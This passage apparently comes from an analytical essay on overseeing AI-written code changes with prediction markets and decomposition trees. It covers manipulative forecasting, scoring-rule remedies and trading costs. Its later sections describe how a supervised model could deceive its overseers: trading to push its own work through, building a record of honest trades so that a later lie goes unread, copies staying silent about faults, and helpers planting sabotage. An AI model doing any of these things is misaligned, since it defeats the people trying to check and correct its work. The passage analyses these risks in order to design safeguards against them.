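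*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* models traders who manipulate the settlement of short cryptocurrency bets. In that model, the market maker loses nothing, and people who bought the contracts for ordinary reasons bear the cost. In the billing market, the company would bear much of the cost because it covers the market maker's losses.

It would be safer for the company to keep authors out of the market altogether than to forbid them only from betting against their own work. Authors who can bet only in favour of their work have a reason to hide its faults.

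### Forecasts that change the decision

Forecasters can influence an outcome without touching the code if somebody acts on their predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who wants the best possible score will predict exactly 70% for these patients, because any higher figure would trigger the care and turn out to be much too high. As a result, they don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die.

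The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, and then choose. But, as with bets on a blocked release, it can only score the forecast for the option it chose. Suppose the billing company has to choose between two repairs, A with a 50% chance of working and B with a 25% chance. It pays one forecaster by the logarithmic score:

honest about both, so the company picks A: ln 0.5 = −0.69

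says A has a 20% chance, so the company picks B: 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster does better by steering the company to the worse repair, because its result is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more competing forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of its rivals. The company considers only the most favourable forecast for each repair. If one forecaster gives A a 20% chance and an honest rival gives it 50%, the company still picks A. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is then −0.92 and the rival's is −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster's expected payment is about −0.22. Steering the company towards a predictable repair no longer helps a forecaster, since it raises the rival's score as well.

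Hudson proves that the company then chooses the best option in every equilibrium. In a simple simulated environment, training models on this competitive score could also remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is rarely true when one of them has found something the others missed. Suppose the company releases a change if the average of two forecasts is at least 0.7. A rival honestly gives the change a 0.8 chance of being sound, while Omar, who has found the double payment, knows the chance is 0.1.

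If Omar reports 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the company blocks the change. That leaves the two with nothing to disagree about, so he earns 0. If he reports 0.6, the company releases the change, and he expects to earn 0.1 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.6. Using only the more favourable forecast would not help, because the company would then release the change whatever Omar reported.

The method also gives two copies of one model no reason to correct a mistake that neither has noticed. If both make the same wrong forecast, each scores 0, just as they would if both were right.

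### When AI systems are the traders

AI systems already trade on these markets, apparently with some success. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, reports a startup founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already captured most of the easy profits and others were building similar systems.

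AI systems have an advantage partly because they can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, many of them too small to be worth a person's time. The best AI systems and the best people were about equally good at forecasting itself. In a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third. If the trend at the time continued, AI would be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027.

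The Kalshi profits came from other traders' mistakes, and an oversight market has few careless gamblers to exploit. AI traders would instead lower the cost of reading. If a model can read two modules for 0.50, the company needs a b of only about 49 and can expect to pay about 25 per change. That makes both methods affordable, but the market would still cost more than running the model directly on all 32 pairs, which would cost 16.

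The more serious difficulty is that the best-informed trader may be the model under supervision, or a copy of it, in which case the price does not give the company an independent opinion. If the model trades purely for profit, the price will be close to its own prediction of the judge's verdict, which the company could get by asking the model and rewarding it with a scoring rule. If the model trades to get its work released, the price will partly measure how large a loss it will accept.

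Honest trading by the model could make a later lie harder to catch. Suppose its trades have been right so often that everyone believes a price of 0.99. At b = 100, the expected reward for reading two modules then falls from about 1 to 0.14. Reviewers stop reading, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies, so they don't notice the first time the model misleads them.

A limit on stakes would not prevent this, because even a small trade can move the price a long way if other traders know it came from the model and follow it. Hiding the trader's identity would reduce this deference, but it would also stop traders from discounting trades by a model they had reason to distrust. If the company sets a limit, it should apply to all copies of the model combined. The company can enforce this more easily than Polymarket can because it controls the accounts, but it may not recognise a different model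 trained on the first one's answers.

Two rounds of trading might work better. Human reviewers and unrelated models would trade first, and the company would record the price. The supervised model and its copies would trade afterwards, if at all. The reviewers would still have a reason to read, because the model could not take their reward by trading before them. The judge could also use a large gap between the two prices to decide which changes to look at. The company should base its decision on the first price, because otherwise the model could wait for its turn and push the price up.

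### Paying for answers in a tree

With a decomposition tree, the company knows the cost in advance. If every task costs 60, a tree of 63 tasks costs 3,780. That is more than the market's expected cost of 3,000, but it includes 31 tasks that check how the modules fit together, which the market figure leaves out.

A helper on a flat fee gains nothing by planting a fault, but also nothing by reading carefully. If the company pays extra for each fault found, it encourages both careful reading and sabotage, as the market does.

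The larger difference is in the reward for facts that nobody asked for. Suppose the helper who tells Ruth about module 12's 30-second retry also knows about the bank's late replies. On the market, someone who put the two facts together could earn up to 161 by betting on the double charge. In the tree, the helper earns the same fee whether or not it mentions the bank, and a copy of the model that wants the change released has a reason to stay silent.

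The company could end every task with an open question, such as "what else could make this change fail?", and give the helper a bonus if a later audit confirms its answer. This would give helpers in the tree some of the incentive that traders have in the market. The company could also penalize a helper when an audit finds a fault that was plain from the material the helper had read. But the penalty works only if the judge can tell what the helper should have noticed, which is hardest when the helper understands the code better than the judge.
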